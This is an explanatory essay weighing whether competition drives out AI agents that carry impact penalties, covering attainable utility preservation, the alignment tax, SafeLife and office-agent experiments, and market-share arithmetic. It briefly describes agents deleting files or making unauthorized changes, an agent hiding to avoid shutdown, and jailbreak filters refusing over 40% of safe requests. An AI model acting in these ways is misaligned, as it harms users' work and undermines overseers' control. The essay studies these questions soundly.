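# Whether Competition Drives Out AI Agents with Impact Penalties

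## Impact penalties and the argument that competition removes them

An impact penalty is a term in an AI agent's objective that lowers the agent's score the more its actions change the world beyond what the task needs. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps by running commands, editing files, sending messages or placing orders and checking the results, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Researchers proposed impact penalties to protect against agents that cause other damage while doing what their designers asked for. But an agent with a penalty may get less done or work more slowly. If so, those who run agents without one may win the customers, the funding or the contest between states, and agents with penalties may disappear even though nobody decided against caution. Whether this would happen depends on several separate claims about technology, markets and law.

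### Side effects and the general form of a penalty

A side effect is a change an agent causes that its task did not call for. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes the worry as agents changing the world "in ways nobody asked for". The standard illustration, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) in *Conservative Agency*, is a factory robot that breaks an expensive machine because its reward leaves something out. Its designers can quickly correct the reward, but the machine stays broken. They can't forbid every kind of damage in advance, because each action can have many effects and nobody can list all the bad ones. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) write in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that it may be easy to reward an agent for making a widget, but it is hard to penalize everything that could go wrong along the way. A general penalty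 on impact would let designers specify only what they want done.

Commercial agents have side effects too. A coding agent told to "clean the folder" may erase work its user wanted to keep. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), an article about file deletions by OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, reports that the rate of destructive behavior in OpenAI's own simulations was 0.019% for Sol, compared with 0.003% for the previous model. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the later GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including those that cause data loss.

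The general form of the penalty is short. Let *a* be a plan the agent could follow, *u(a)* its utility (how well the plan does the task), *I(a)* its impact, a number of zero or more, and *R* a positive number, the impact allowance. The agent chooses the plan that maximizes

*u(a) − I(a)/R*

This version appears in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (2020), by TurnTrout, the online name of the researcher Alex Turner. *R* sets how much impact the agent accepts for one more unit of task success, so a larger *R* means a weaker penalty and a bolder agent. Papers often multiply the impact by a penalty weight, λ (lambda), which equals 1/*R*.

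An alternative is a hard cap, under which the agent takes the best plan whose impact does not exceed *R*. Donald Hobson, a commenter on the post, preferred the cap, arguing that subtracting a penalty would still allow a plan with enormous impact if its utility were even larger. TurnTrout replied that utility in this setup is always between 0 and 1. Any plan with an impact above *R* therefore scores below zero, and the agent does better by doing nothing, provided that doing nothing has no impact. This answers the objection as stated but leaves open whether *R* is low enough.

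### Attainable utility preservation

The formula does not specify how to measure *I*. According to the survey in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), most methods penalize departures from a baseline, often a world in which the agent does nothing. They differ in what they count as a departure. Some count the states of the world that the agent has made unreachable. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner developed with several co-authors, counts changes in what the agent could achieve if it had other goals.

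In the 2020 version, with the symbols adapted so that *R* keeps its meaning as the impact allowance, the agent's reward for an action becomes

*r*ᴬᵁᴾ*(s, a) = r(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|*

Here *s* is the current state of the world, *a* is now a single action, *r(s, a)* is the ordinary task reward, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The designers supply *n* auxiliary goals, numbered by *i*, and Σ sums over them. *Qᵢ(s, a)* is the most reward the agent could still collect on goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as it could, with later reward counting for somewhat less. The vertical bars mean that only the size of a change matters, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The later version averages the changes, whereas the 2019 version divided their sum by the total the agent could attain on the auxiliary goals after doing nothing.

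Suppose a robot can cross a factory floor by a shortcut, for a reward of 10, or by a longer way, for a reward of 9. The shortcut knocks over a machine. If the robot stood still, it could earn 8, 5 and 6 on three auxiliary goals. After the shortcut it could earn only 2, 5 and 3, an average change of 3. The longer way changes none of these, so it still scores 9. With λ at 0.5, the shortcut scores 8.5 and the robot takes the longer way. With λ at 0.2, the shortcut scores 9.4, so the robot takes it and knocks over the machine.

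The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything the designers care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random in 2019, and a year later they got useful results in a much larger game world with a single random goal. Their explanation is that the ability to reach one goal tends to be correlated with the ability to reach others. Breaking a vase, for example, makes every goal that involves vases harder to reach. An agent that preserves its ability to reach arbitrary goals will therefore usually preserve its ability to reach the goal its designers meant.

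Much of the design work went into defining the comparison with doing nothing. If the agent compared the present with the starting state, it would count changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands, as damage. If it compared the present with a world in which it had never acted, it could have reason to undo its own good work. For example, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then throw the vase away, because the vase would have been lost without the robot. Turner and colleagues therefore had the agent compare acting with not acting at each step, starting from the current state.

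AUP also penalizes gains in an agent's ability to reach goals, not just losses, to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. An agent that expects its designers to switch it off could hide, which would leave it more able to reach its goals than being off would, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. But money, computing power and access to other systems also make an agent more able to reach almost any goal. AUP therefore penalizes the agent for acquiring them, while a firm fighting for market share may want its agents to do so.

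### What commercial agents have instead

Public documents don't show any developer training a commercial agent on AUP or another formal measure of impact, though developers publish only part of what goes into training. One practical obstacle is that AUP requires the agent to learn how well it could do at each auxiliary goal. Another is that it offers no principled way to choose λ, as Overman and Bayati (2026) point out in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. That paper adapts the idea to language-model agents by replacing the learned estimates with scores from a group of overseers.

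Commercial agents have cruder limits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a coding agent that works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where network access is off by default and the agent can edit only the current project. When a command fails in the sandbox, the user can approve running it outside with full access. For Codex's command-line version, *The Agentic Blast Radius* adds a detector for dangerous commands and an automatic reviewer. OpenAI also trained the model with a simulated user who made edits that conflicted with the agent's, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. This training comes closest to an impact penalty because it builds the limit into the model's objective. But it covers only one kind of damage, which OpenAI had already noticed, and general impact measures were supposed to avoid the need to list harms case by case.

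Researchers have tried an explicit penalty on language-model agents in at least one setting that resembles office work. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents ask one another for favors, some of which can harm an absent team. Penalizing such harm reduced the share of risky favors that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of all favors granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the requesters' success rate fell by the same amount. The experimenters defined the penalized harm beforehand, so this penalty is again related to AUP but is not AUP itself.

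Evidence about sandboxes, permission checks and blocks on irreversible actions therefore bears on impact penalties by analogy. In each case, someone gives up part of what an agent could do in exchange for less unwanted change, and can often reverse that choice. But a sandbox forbids an action outright and a permission check takes up a person's attention, whereas a penalty weighs each action's impact against its usefulness and needs nobody to watch. People's tolerance of approval prompts is some evidence of their patience with safety limits in general, but very little evidence of how much AUP would reduce a modern agent's task success.

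### Gradual disempowerment

The factory robot causes sudden, visible damage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower danger, in which AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, and they lose their influence there without any takeover. The paper argues that these systems serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems cannot run without human labor and thought. It argues that AI weakens both. For example, a state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. Competition drives much of this change, since companies that keep strict human oversight "would likely find themselves at a significant competitive disadvantage" against those that hand substantial control to AI. This argument is based on reasoning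 about incentives, and it concerns human oversight, which can slow a firm down in ways that an automatic penalty would not. It applies to impact penalties only to the extent that they also hold an agent back.

### The argument in premises

Four terms make the argument easier to state. An operator is whoever runs an agent and can set its limits, whether a firm, a state body or an individual user. A developer is the company that trains and sells the model on which the agent runs. A penalized agent works under an impact penalty or a practical substitute for one, and an unconstrained agent does the same work with no such limit or a clearly weaker one. The argument then runs:

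1. Penalties cost performance: a penalized agent does worse than an unconstrained one, or takes more time or money to do as well.
2. Operators whose agents perform better gain ground on the rest.
3. Operators are free to choose how strong the penalty is, and may choose none.
4. Nothing else rewards caution enough to offset the cost.
5. So penalized agents become rare.

The loss in premise 1 is an example of what AI safety researchers call the alignment tax, which is the performance, money or time given up by using a safer system instead of the best unsafe one. The tax can be negative. An agent that refrains from deleting its user's files may save a day's work, and if this happens often enough, the penalized agent is the better product and the argument does not apply. If the tax is positive, its size still matters, because premise 4 compares it with the gains from caution.

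Premise 2 can operate in two ways. The first is selection, in which buyers and investors favor unconstrained agents, which multiply and displace the penalized ones. The second is that operators see a rival pulling ahead and turn down their own agents' penalties. This is probably much faster, since changing a setting takes less time than losing a market. It also doesn't require any cautious firm to fail, so it leaves no bankruptcies as evidence.

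Premise 3 already holds, at least in part, for many of the practical substitutes. Codex users, for instance, can open the agent's network access project by project. The premise describes voluntary restraint, meaning limits that a developer or operator keeps without being legally required to. It fails wherever a law, or a developer's refusal to sell the unrestricted version, takes the choice away.

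The argument depends most on Premise 4, which is also the hardest to establish because it denies that customers, courts, insurers and regulators together reward caution enough. The premise may be false for harms that can be attributed to a particular agent but true for diffuse ones. If an agent deletes a company's database, the company can sue or take its business elsewhere, which gives the operator its own reason to prevent the harm. Gradual disempowerment, however, has many contributors and affects everyone. A market could therefore reward agents for leaving databases alone without rewarding them at all for leaving human influence intact.

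Turner, who works on impact measures himself, has also raised the worry about competition. He listed reasons for pessimism about impact measures after a grantmaker who was recommending money for his work voiced doubts about its direction. Near the top, he wrote that competitive and social pressure leads people to cut corners on safety measures, especially those that add overhead. The overhead he meant was extra computation, the time needed to build the measure in, and longer training if designers start with a very timid agent and loosen it step by step. He added that low-impact agents might be much harder to put to useful work. He brainstormed the list in five minutes and said only that he agreed with each point or thought a sensible critic could raise it. But he repeated the competitive worry later, when he explained why he was not especially excited about using impact measures to restrain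 advanced AI and valued the research more for clarifying concepts. His 2020 post on choosing *R* presented its results partly as a way to make impact-limited agents more competitive.

One entry on the list makes a stronger claim than the five steps above. Turner imagined a world that knows how to build powerful AI but not how to align it, where people try to reach safety with the help of low-impact agents. He wrote that the first person to set the agent's aggressiveness too high, or to discard the impact measure, "ends the game". This could happen without anyone losing market share, even if ninety-nine of a hundred operators kept their penalties. The market argument reaches a weaker conclusion and assumes less powerful technology. It requires only agents that sell and penalties with drawbacks that buyers notice.

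## What an impact penalty costs the agent that carries it

The first premise of the argument is that a penalized agent does worse than an unconstrained one, because an agent with fewer limits can do everything a limited agent can do and more. This reasoning fits an ideal planner better than it fits real agents. Experiments with penalties and other safeguards have found heavy losses, no loss and, in some cases, gains.

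### The dominance argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines that some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while less responsible companies tell theirs only not to get caught. He expects the less restricted agents to do better in general because they have more options. They may seldom break the law, but they can do so when it would be advantageous and nobody would notice. This is one step in his wider argument that competition will shape AI agents much as natural selection shapes species.

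Suppose the unconstrained agent chooses from a set of plans *B*, and the limited agent chooses from a subset *A*. The best plan in *A* is also in *B*, so the best plan in *B* must be at least as good. The same conclusion holds for an impact penalty, even though it leaves every plan in *B* available. The penalized agent chooses the plan with the highest *u(a) − I(a)/R*, and the utility of that plan can't exceed the highest utility in *B*.

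"At least as good" includes ties. If the most useful plan also has little impact, as when an agent corrects a spelling mistake in one file, the penalty doesn't make the agent less useful. The argument also assumes that the objective is correct, that the agent plans well and that side effects cost the operator nothing.

A higher score may not mean a better result if the objective leaves something out. The factory robot that breaks a machine can earn a high reward and still leave its owner worse off. Many tests of commercial agents have the same gap because they count only finished tasks. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent completes a harmless request but also does damage, for example by deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. Users may overlook the harm because the apparent success reassures them. On a test that doesn't measure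 such damage, a reckless agent can outrank a careful one that finishes slightly fewer tasks.

An agent that plans poorly can do worse when it has an extra option. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can undo their mistakes by returning to an earlier checkpoint. It proves a version of the dominance result: letting an agent return to more checkpoints can't lower its best achievable success rate. The paper describes this as a statement about capacity, not a guarantee of performance, and its experiments support the distinction. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, an agent using an older undo method completed 47.7% of tasks on average across three benchmarks, while a basic agent with no undo method completed 62.9%. On one of the benchmarks, the older method rolled back about three times per task, roughly three times as often as the paper's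 new method.

### How the strength of the penalty sets the cost

Suppose a firm asks an agent to move its customer records to a new system. A careful plan copies the records and leaves the old system running, for a utility of 6 and an impact of 2. An aggressive plan shuts down the old system and rewrites every program that used it, for a utility of 9 and an impact of 14. The agent can also do nothing, which scores zero.

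| Impact allowance *R* | Score of careful plan | Score of aggressive plan | Agent's choice | Utility to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −2 | −47 | Do nothing | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | −5 | Careful | 6 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | Tie | 6 or 9 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 7.6 | Aggressive | 9 |

Turner derived a general rule for the switch. A plan with more utility and more impact overtakes another when *R* exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra utility, here (14 − 2)/(9 − 6) = 4. An operator who sets *R* at 1 therefore gets 6, while a rival who sets it at 10 gets 9, which is half as much again. (On Turner's scale from 0 to 1, the utilities would be a tenth as large and every value of *R* ten times as large, and nothing else would change.)

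He also proved that when *R* is small enough, the agent takes the best of the plans with the least impact, which usually means doing nothing. He proved too that when *R* is large enough, it takes the plan with the highest utility, whatever the impact, as an ordinary maximizer would. With such a large *R*, an operator could still truthfully tell customers that the agent has an impact penalty, even though the penalty no longer affects what the agent does.

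Turner advises starting with a very low *R* and raising it slowly until the agent does useful work. He worked out when this is safe. Suppose every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3 in utility on a scale from 0 to 1. Then the agent can't choose a catastrophic plan until *R* is at least three times as high as it needs to be for a reasonable one. This margin protects an operator who stops once the agent is useful, but not one who keeps raising *R* until the agent matches a competitor's, since the competitor may be raising *R* too.

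Raising *R* in small steps can also mislead an operator. In the example, an operator who raises it from 1 to 2 and then to 3 sees no change in what the agent does, and may conclude that loosening the limit is harmless. But when *R* goes just past 4, the impact jumps sevenfold. Competition could therefore lead operators to gradually weaken a penalty until it is gone, without anyone deciding to remove it.

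Another of Turner's results is more encouraging for penalized agents. As *R* rises, each new plan brings less extra utility per unit of extra impact than the one before. Moving from doing nothing to the careful plan brings 3 units of utility per unit of impact, while moving from there to the aggressive plan brings only a quarter of a unit. An operator who starts with an unconstrained agent therefore loses the least utility per unit of impact on the first cuts. Suppose the agent also had an extreme plan with a utility of 9.2 and an impact of 60. A weak penalty, with *R* at 100, would make it choose the aggressive plan instead. The operator would lose about 2% of the utility and avoid more than three quarters of the impact. So strict penalties may reduce performance while weak ones hardly affect it.

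These figures include only the utility of the task. Suppose each unit of impact also costs the operator 0.3 in repairs and complaints. The careful plan is then worth 5.4 and the aggressive one 4.8, so the operator with the stricter penalty does better. The two plans are worth the same when a unit of impact costs the operator 0.25, which is 1/*R* at the point where the agent switches plans. But if the damage falls on other people, the operator still gains 9 from the aggressive plan and 6 from the careful one.

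### Performance, money and time

A penalty can burden an operator with more than lost utility. Jan Leike, who worked on aligning language models at OpenAI, describes three kinds of burden in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is the capability a model loses compared with an unaligned version. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computing and pay for people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before an aligned model is ready. An impact penalty could bring all three, since the agent may pass up its best plan, engineers have to build and train the impact measure, and raising *R* from a cautious starting value takes time.

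Leike proposes measuring the performance tax as the extra compute an aligned model needs at run time to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. He thinks even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because API customers can easily switch to another model.

This measure works well for a slightly less accurate model, since a second attempt often corrects a mistake, but less well for an impact penalty. In the example, more computing raises utility from 6 to 9 only if the extra search finds a new plan that is both useful and low in impact. More capable agents may find such plans more often, in which case the tax would shrink as models improve, even with the same penalty.

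Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, makes a similar division, comparing a safe system with its rivals on performance, cost and date (how soon someone can build it). He rated impact penalties as competitive on cost and fairly competitive on date, but his rating for performance depended on the scenario. In a long struggle between powerful factions that each rely on AI advisers, he suspected that penalized advisers would do very badly, because an adviser to a world leader must have an impact to be useful. If AI agents instead took over the economy gradually over several decades, he thought penalized agents could compete.

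Kokotajlo called these ratings "mere hot takes" and gave no reason for the optimistic one. His essay also gives a reason to doubt it, which is that over a long period, minor differences in performance and cost have time to outweigh differences in luck. Penalized agents might do nearly as well as others in the gradual scenario and still lose, because a small disadvantage has the longest time to take effect there.

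In a 2025 talk on whether good values can survive competition, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a different distinction. Some of the disadvantage comes from the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue a value, but some can come from the value itself. His example is a moral rule that forbids certain acts regardless of their results. An agent that follows the rule perfectly still gives up whatever it would have gained from those acts.

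Impact penalties put an agent at a disadvantage in two ways. A crude measure that treats harmless changes as damage makes the agent avoid useful actions needlessly, and better research can fix that. But even a perfect measure would steer the agent away from the plan with an impact of 14, because the penalty is meant to discourage high-impact plans. Technical progress can therefore reduce the disadvantage, but can't be relied on to eliminate it.

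### Limits that make a product worth buying

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that people invoke the alignment tax too readily against any method that limits what a system can do. His main example is the language model. A base model, trained only to continue text, can produce almost anything but is of little use for most paid work. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, which greatly narrows what it writes and creates most of its commercial value. Millidge concludes that buyers are often willing to give up some capability for reliability, and that they are right to do so.

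Leike's essay gives an example in which the performance tax was strongly negative. OpenAI had people compare answers from InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model, with answers from the base model GPT-3. On average, they significantly preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when the larger model had worked examples to imitate. However, Leike notes that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may add a tax of their own when a model refuses legitimate requests.

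Millidge also points out that some capabilities have no commercial value. In the classic story of an AI that turns the universe into paperclips, the AI plans billions of years ahead. No customer would pay for that, so limiting how far ahead an AI plans would cost almost nothing. He adds that a small tax is fatal only in a very efficient market, and that governments can impose the tax on everyone. In these last two replies, he accepts that the cost exists but disputes whether it matters.

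His first point applies to impact penalties only in part. Training a model to follow instructions gives it information about what the user wants, but a penalty on changes in the agent's ability to pursue randomly chosen goals gives it much less. Such a penalty may still stop the agent from deleting a folder the user needs, which buyers would value. The limit on planning billions of years ahead barely reduces an agent's usefulness, because nobody wants it to plan that far ahead. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), however, also discourages gains in money and computing power that many firms would pay an agent to make.

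### Impact penalties in SafeLife

Researchers measured how much explicit impact penalties reduce an agent's performance in SafeLife, a game for testing AI agents. The game takes place on a grid where cells live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. The agent earns points by building patterns in marked places or by removing red ones. The grid also contains scattered, fragile green patterns, and breaking them doesn't affect the agent's score. The researchers measured side effects by the damage to these green patterns.

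Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, tried a very simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. They tested each agent on 100 levels of each type, and the penalty almost always lowered performance. With larger penalties, the agents tended to do nothing and never finished. On levels where new cells kept appearing at random, the agents destroyed the new growth to bring the grid closer to its starting state. When the task was only to find the exit, even fairly mild penalties almost completely prevented the agents from finding it and did not improve their safety score.

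Much of this loss came from a poor measure of impact, which counted changes the agent hadn't caused. AUP avoids that problem. A year later, Turner and colleagues tested AUP on four tasks in SafeLife, comparing it with the same learning method without a penalty.

| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns amid random growth | 111% | 39% |
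| Build patterns, few fragile patterns nearby | Higher | 28% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, many fragile patterns nearby | Lower | 63% |

The penalized agent earned more on two of the four tasks. Wainwright and Eckersley had suggested that avoiding side effects must reduce performance. Turner and his co-authors replied that this may be true of a perfect agent but not necessarily of one that is still learning. They suspected that the penalty acted as a hint during training, because on one task the agent learned faster once the penalty was switched on. On the task with many fragile patterns, however, the penalized agent earned less and took much longer, about 780 steps per level compared with 472.

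The strength of the penalty also mattered here. In separate runs on one of the building tasks, the agent with the standard penalty kept 98% of the reward and caused just over half the side effects. At five times that strength the agent became more cautious, and at higher strengths it stopped moving.

These results show that a penalty can work without hurting an agent's performance, and can even improve it. But the agents were small networks playing a grid game, tested on the same levels they had trained on. The gains also depended on the agents learning imperfectly. As agents get closer to finding the best available plan, a penalty corrects fewer of their mistakes, and the dominance argument describes them better.

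### Safeguards on language-model agents

In more recent agents, too, a penalty's effect on performance depends on its strength. In a text adventure game with moral choices, Overman and Bayati found that an agent with a moderate penalty earned an average reward of 55.5, compared with 54.0 for an unconstrained agent, and committed fewer ethical violations (12.7%, down from 21.5%). A strict penalty cut the reward to 39.5. The small gain under the moderate penalty is well within the variation between runs, so at best that penalty did not reduce reward. Even a penalty on one narrow kind of harm can make an agent less successful, as it did in *The Helpful Agent Problem*.

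Most evidence on commercial models concerns other safeguards. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorized, and a program checked whether the agent made any others, such as canceling a whole series of meetings when the user asked it to cancel one. The agents met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made at least one unauthorized change in 15.2%.

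The models differed widely in how careful they were, and the careful ones did about as well at the tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of runs and made unauthorized changes in 23.9%, while GPT-5.4 met the goal in 88.1% and made unauthorized changes in 7.5%. Across all eleven models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated. If caution necessarily made tasks much harder to complete, the most careful models should have finished clearly fewer of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most careful model, tied for the lowest goal rate, 85.6%, but the model it tied with made unauthorized changes more than three times as often.

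A comparison between models can't isolate the effect of caution on performance, though, because a better model may be both more capable and more careful. The same researchers also added safeguards to individual models. On 115 of the tasks, they told three models to ask for confirmation before making changes. Unauthorized changes fell by 52% to 71%, but the share of goals met fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Having the agent show a preview of each change lowered the share of goals met by less, but it significantly reduced unauthorized changes in only one of the models.

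Part of the loss may come from the design of the test. In the main experiment, a run ended with the model's first final reply. If the same rule applied to the safeguards, an agent that stopped to confirm a clear request would fail the task, whereas a real user could have answered "yes" and let it continue. The real loss would then be the user's time and attention, which the test didn't measure. Even so, the contrast with the results across models suggests that caution interferes less with tasks when a model can tell which actions need it than when an operator imposes the same check on everything.

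Testing a safeguard on one measure can miss large drawbacks that appear on others. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports examples among jailbreak defenses, which try to stop users from tricking a chatbot into harmful answers. Eleven defenses were tested on six small open models. They rarely improved the models' abilities, and nearly all of them reduced accuracy on at least one test. One filter, which blocks text that looks statistically unusual, left accuracy on mathematics and reasoning questions almost unchanged, but models with this filter refused outright more than 40% of a set of ordinary, safe requests, compared with less than 3% without it. Another method, which runs each request several times with small alterations, raised one model's delay and energy use by more than 400%. These were chatbots that faced hostile users, not agents that caused side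 effects, so the results are little help in estimating how much an impact penalty would hamper an agent.

### Undo as a safeguard that can raise success

The clearest gains come from letting agents undo their actions. The dominance argument counts against most limits because they remove options, but it supports this safeguard, which adds one. In Yu and colleagues' method, a reviewer (another call to the same model) periodically checks the agent's progress. If the agent has gone wrong, the system restores an earlier checkpoint but keeps a record of lessons from the failed attempt. The three benchmarks covered household tasks in a text world, simulated science experiments and open-ended questions that require tools. With DeepSeek-V3, average success rose from 62.9% to 69.4%. Two other models gained about 8 and 5 points.

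On the science tasks, rollback alone raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate only slightly, from 67.9% as a basic agent to 69.4%. Keeping a record of lessons without rollback raised it to 70.5%, and combining the two raised it to 76.8%. The full method also made almost ten extra model calls per task. In Kokotajlo's terms, it made the agent more competitive on performance but less competitive on cost.

Better ways to undo actions could also reduce how much useful work an operator loses to the impact penalty itself. Turner and his co-authors showed that AUP penalizes an action only lightly if the agent can easily reverse it. If a company keeps reliable backups, for example, a penalized agent can edit the company's files freely, because the edits barely count as impact. The full penalty then applies only to actions that nobody can undo.

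Many actions are hard or impossible to undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts agents' actions by how reversible they are, and its last class contains actions that have no remedy or whose remedy costs too much. An email to a customer probably belongs in that class. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, half of the runs with unauthorized changes included one that people outside the user's workspace could see. Restoring a checkpoint in those runs would have repaired the user's own records, but it would not have recalled a message already sent. The ability to undo actions therefore makes caution worthwhile where agents work on files and databases, but helps much less where they deal with other people.

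### Faster work and finished products

All these experiments measure how well an agent does its own task, but a firm competes on what it delivers, and the two can change by very different amounts. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Something other than coding speed evidently limited the rest of the process, perhaps testing, review or deciding what to build.

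The study compares programmers with and without AI, so it doesn't measure how much a penalty hurts an agent's performance. But it suggests that a firm may lose less from using a slower agent than the agent's test scores imply. Suppose a six-hour job takes one hour of an agent's work and five hours of review and testing by people. A penalty that makes the agent 20% slower adds 12 minutes, or about 3% of the total, which a customer might not notice.

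This protection covers only delay, so it doesn't help an agent whose penalty rules out the plan the job requires. It also depends on people doing most of the work around the agent. If the firm also gives review and testing to penalized agents, and each is 20% slower, the whole job takes 20% longer.

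## How a performance cost becomes a loss of market share

The argument's second premise is that operators whose agents perform better eventually take market share from the rest. On this premise, a firm whose jobs take 3% longer because its agents have an impact penalty would lose market share, though not immediately. Whether the loss takes two years or sixty depends on how the slower work leads customers to switch to competitors.

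### Natural selection among AI agents

Hendrycks starts from the geneticist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals differ (variation), later individuals resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants spread faster than others (differential fitness). The conditions don't require genes, so Hendrycks also applies them to musical genres, car designs and web browsers. Microsoft kept users from removing Internet Explorer, but people moved to better browsers anyway. Internet Explorer's successor, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

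AI agents can meet all three conditions. Companies will give their agents different goals and limits. Developers base new agents on old ones, and even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before. Agents that are more accurate or cheaper will get more users. Hendrycks concludes that even if some developers build agents that care about people, others will build less scrupulous ones that outcompete them. This conclusion depends on the dominance argument.

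With an impact penalty, the trait that varies is the impact allowance *R*. Operators choose different values, and a copied agent keeps the original's setting. If agents with a larger *R* win more work, they become more common. But the three conditions don't determine the direction or speed of the change. If buyers avoid agents that delete files, for example, the same process favors a small *R*.

Selection could be slow even if many agents compete fiercely, because the difference in performance between them could be small. Hendrycks overlooks this possibility. He treats the strength of selection as a question of degree, and thinks anyone who expects it to be weak must argue that AI systems will adapt slowly, that there won't be many different agents and that they won't compete much.

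### Displacement, copying and loosening

Competition can remove or weaken a penalty in three ways. In displacement, operators without penalties take customers from operators with them, which then shrink or close. In copying, operators with penalties see a rival doing better and switch off their own. In loosening, they keep the penalty but raise *R*.

Hendrycks's account includes both displacement and copying, since he expects companies with less capable designs to imitate more capable ones. Loosening is easier to miss than copying, which shows up in changed settings and product announcements. Few operators have a reason to report how strong a limit is, so loosening may never become public. A survey would also still count an operator with a very large *R* as penalized, so the fifth step of the argument, that penalized agents become rare, could be technically false even as the protection disappears.

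### The arithmetic of displacement

Let *P* be the market share of penalized operators and *U* the share of unconstrained ones. A group's growth factor, *g*, is its size at the end of a period divided by its size at the start, so growth of 8% gives a factor of 1.08. Each period multiplies the ratio of the two shares by the ratio of the two growth factors. After *t* periods,

*Pₜ/Uₜ = (P₀/U₀) · (gₚ/gᵤ)ᵗ*

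Suppose penalized operators start with 90% of the market, so the ratio *P/U* is 9. When their share has fallen to 10%, the ratio is 1/9, which is 81 times smaller. The time this takes is the logarithm of 81 divided by the logarithm of *gᵤ/gₚ*.

| Quarterly growth, penalized | Quarterly growth, unconstrained | Ratio of growth factors | Quarters until shares are equal | Quarters until penalized share is 10% |
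|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10% | 1.019 | 120 | 240 |
| 5% | 10% | 1.048 | 47 | 94 |
| 0% | 10% | 1.10 | 23 | 46 |

In the top row, penalized operators lose less than 0.2 percentage points of market share in the first quarter and take 60 years to fall to a 10% share. Even in the bottom row, where they don't grow at all while their rivals grow 10% every quarter, the fall takes more than 11 years. Few commercial AI agents existed five years ago, and the technology changes completely in far less than 11 years.

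Suppose a firm earns 10 each quarter on every 100 of capital and reinvests all of it, so that it grows by 10%. If a penalty reduces those earnings to 8, the firm grows by 8%, as in the top row. The penalty has a substantial cost, a fifth of the firm's profit, but displacement is still very slow.

If margins are thin and firms earn only 2 on every 100, the same penalty leaves the penalized firm with no profit. It does not grow while its rivals grow by 2% a quarter, and the fall in market share from 90% to 10% takes about 222 quarters, hardly less than before. But the firm now has no profit to cover losses in a bad year. If the penalty costs slightly more than 2, the firm loses money every quarter and closes when its reserves run out, however slowly its rivals are growing. So where margins are thin, many penalized firms may close within a short period instead of losing market share gradually.

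A small difference in performance can also produce a large difference in growth. If buyers can compare two agents side by side and most pick the better one, an agent that is 2% worse may lose far more than 2% of new customers. Rank matters more for some kinds of work than for others. A bookkeeping firm needs correct accounts, and an agent with an impact penalty is good enough if it keeps them correct. A trading firm that profits only by acting before its competitors can't accept an agent that is slightly slower than theirs.

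The formula assumes that the growth gap stays constant, but it may narrow because some advantages shrink as more operators have them. For example, an agent can gain a lot by grabbing scarce computing power before its rivals react, but it gains little if they all do the same. If the advantage vanished once unconstrained operators held half the market, constrained operators would stop losing market share, and the two kinds of agent would coexist.

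Hendrycks would object to counting in quarters. He argues that what matters is the number of generations, and that AI generations can be extremely short. This is a fair point about agents but a weaker one about firms, which still need time to win customers, hire people and raise money. Short generations could matter most inside a single firm. Suppose a manager runs both kinds of agent and each week shifts work toward whichever produced more, so that the ratio of unpenalized to penalized agents' work grows by 10% a week. The penalized agents' share of the work would then fall from 90% to 10% in 46 weeks. But the manager chooses what to count, and could also count the damage the agents do.

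### Why copying is faster

The market share of penalized operators also falls when some of them copy their competitors and drop the penalty, even if both groups grow equally fast. If one in ten of the remaining penalized operators does so each quarter, their share falls from 90% to 10% in about 21 quarters, or just over five years. If one in four does, it takes eight quarters. A developer can make the change even faster by switching a default, which affects all its customers' agents at once.

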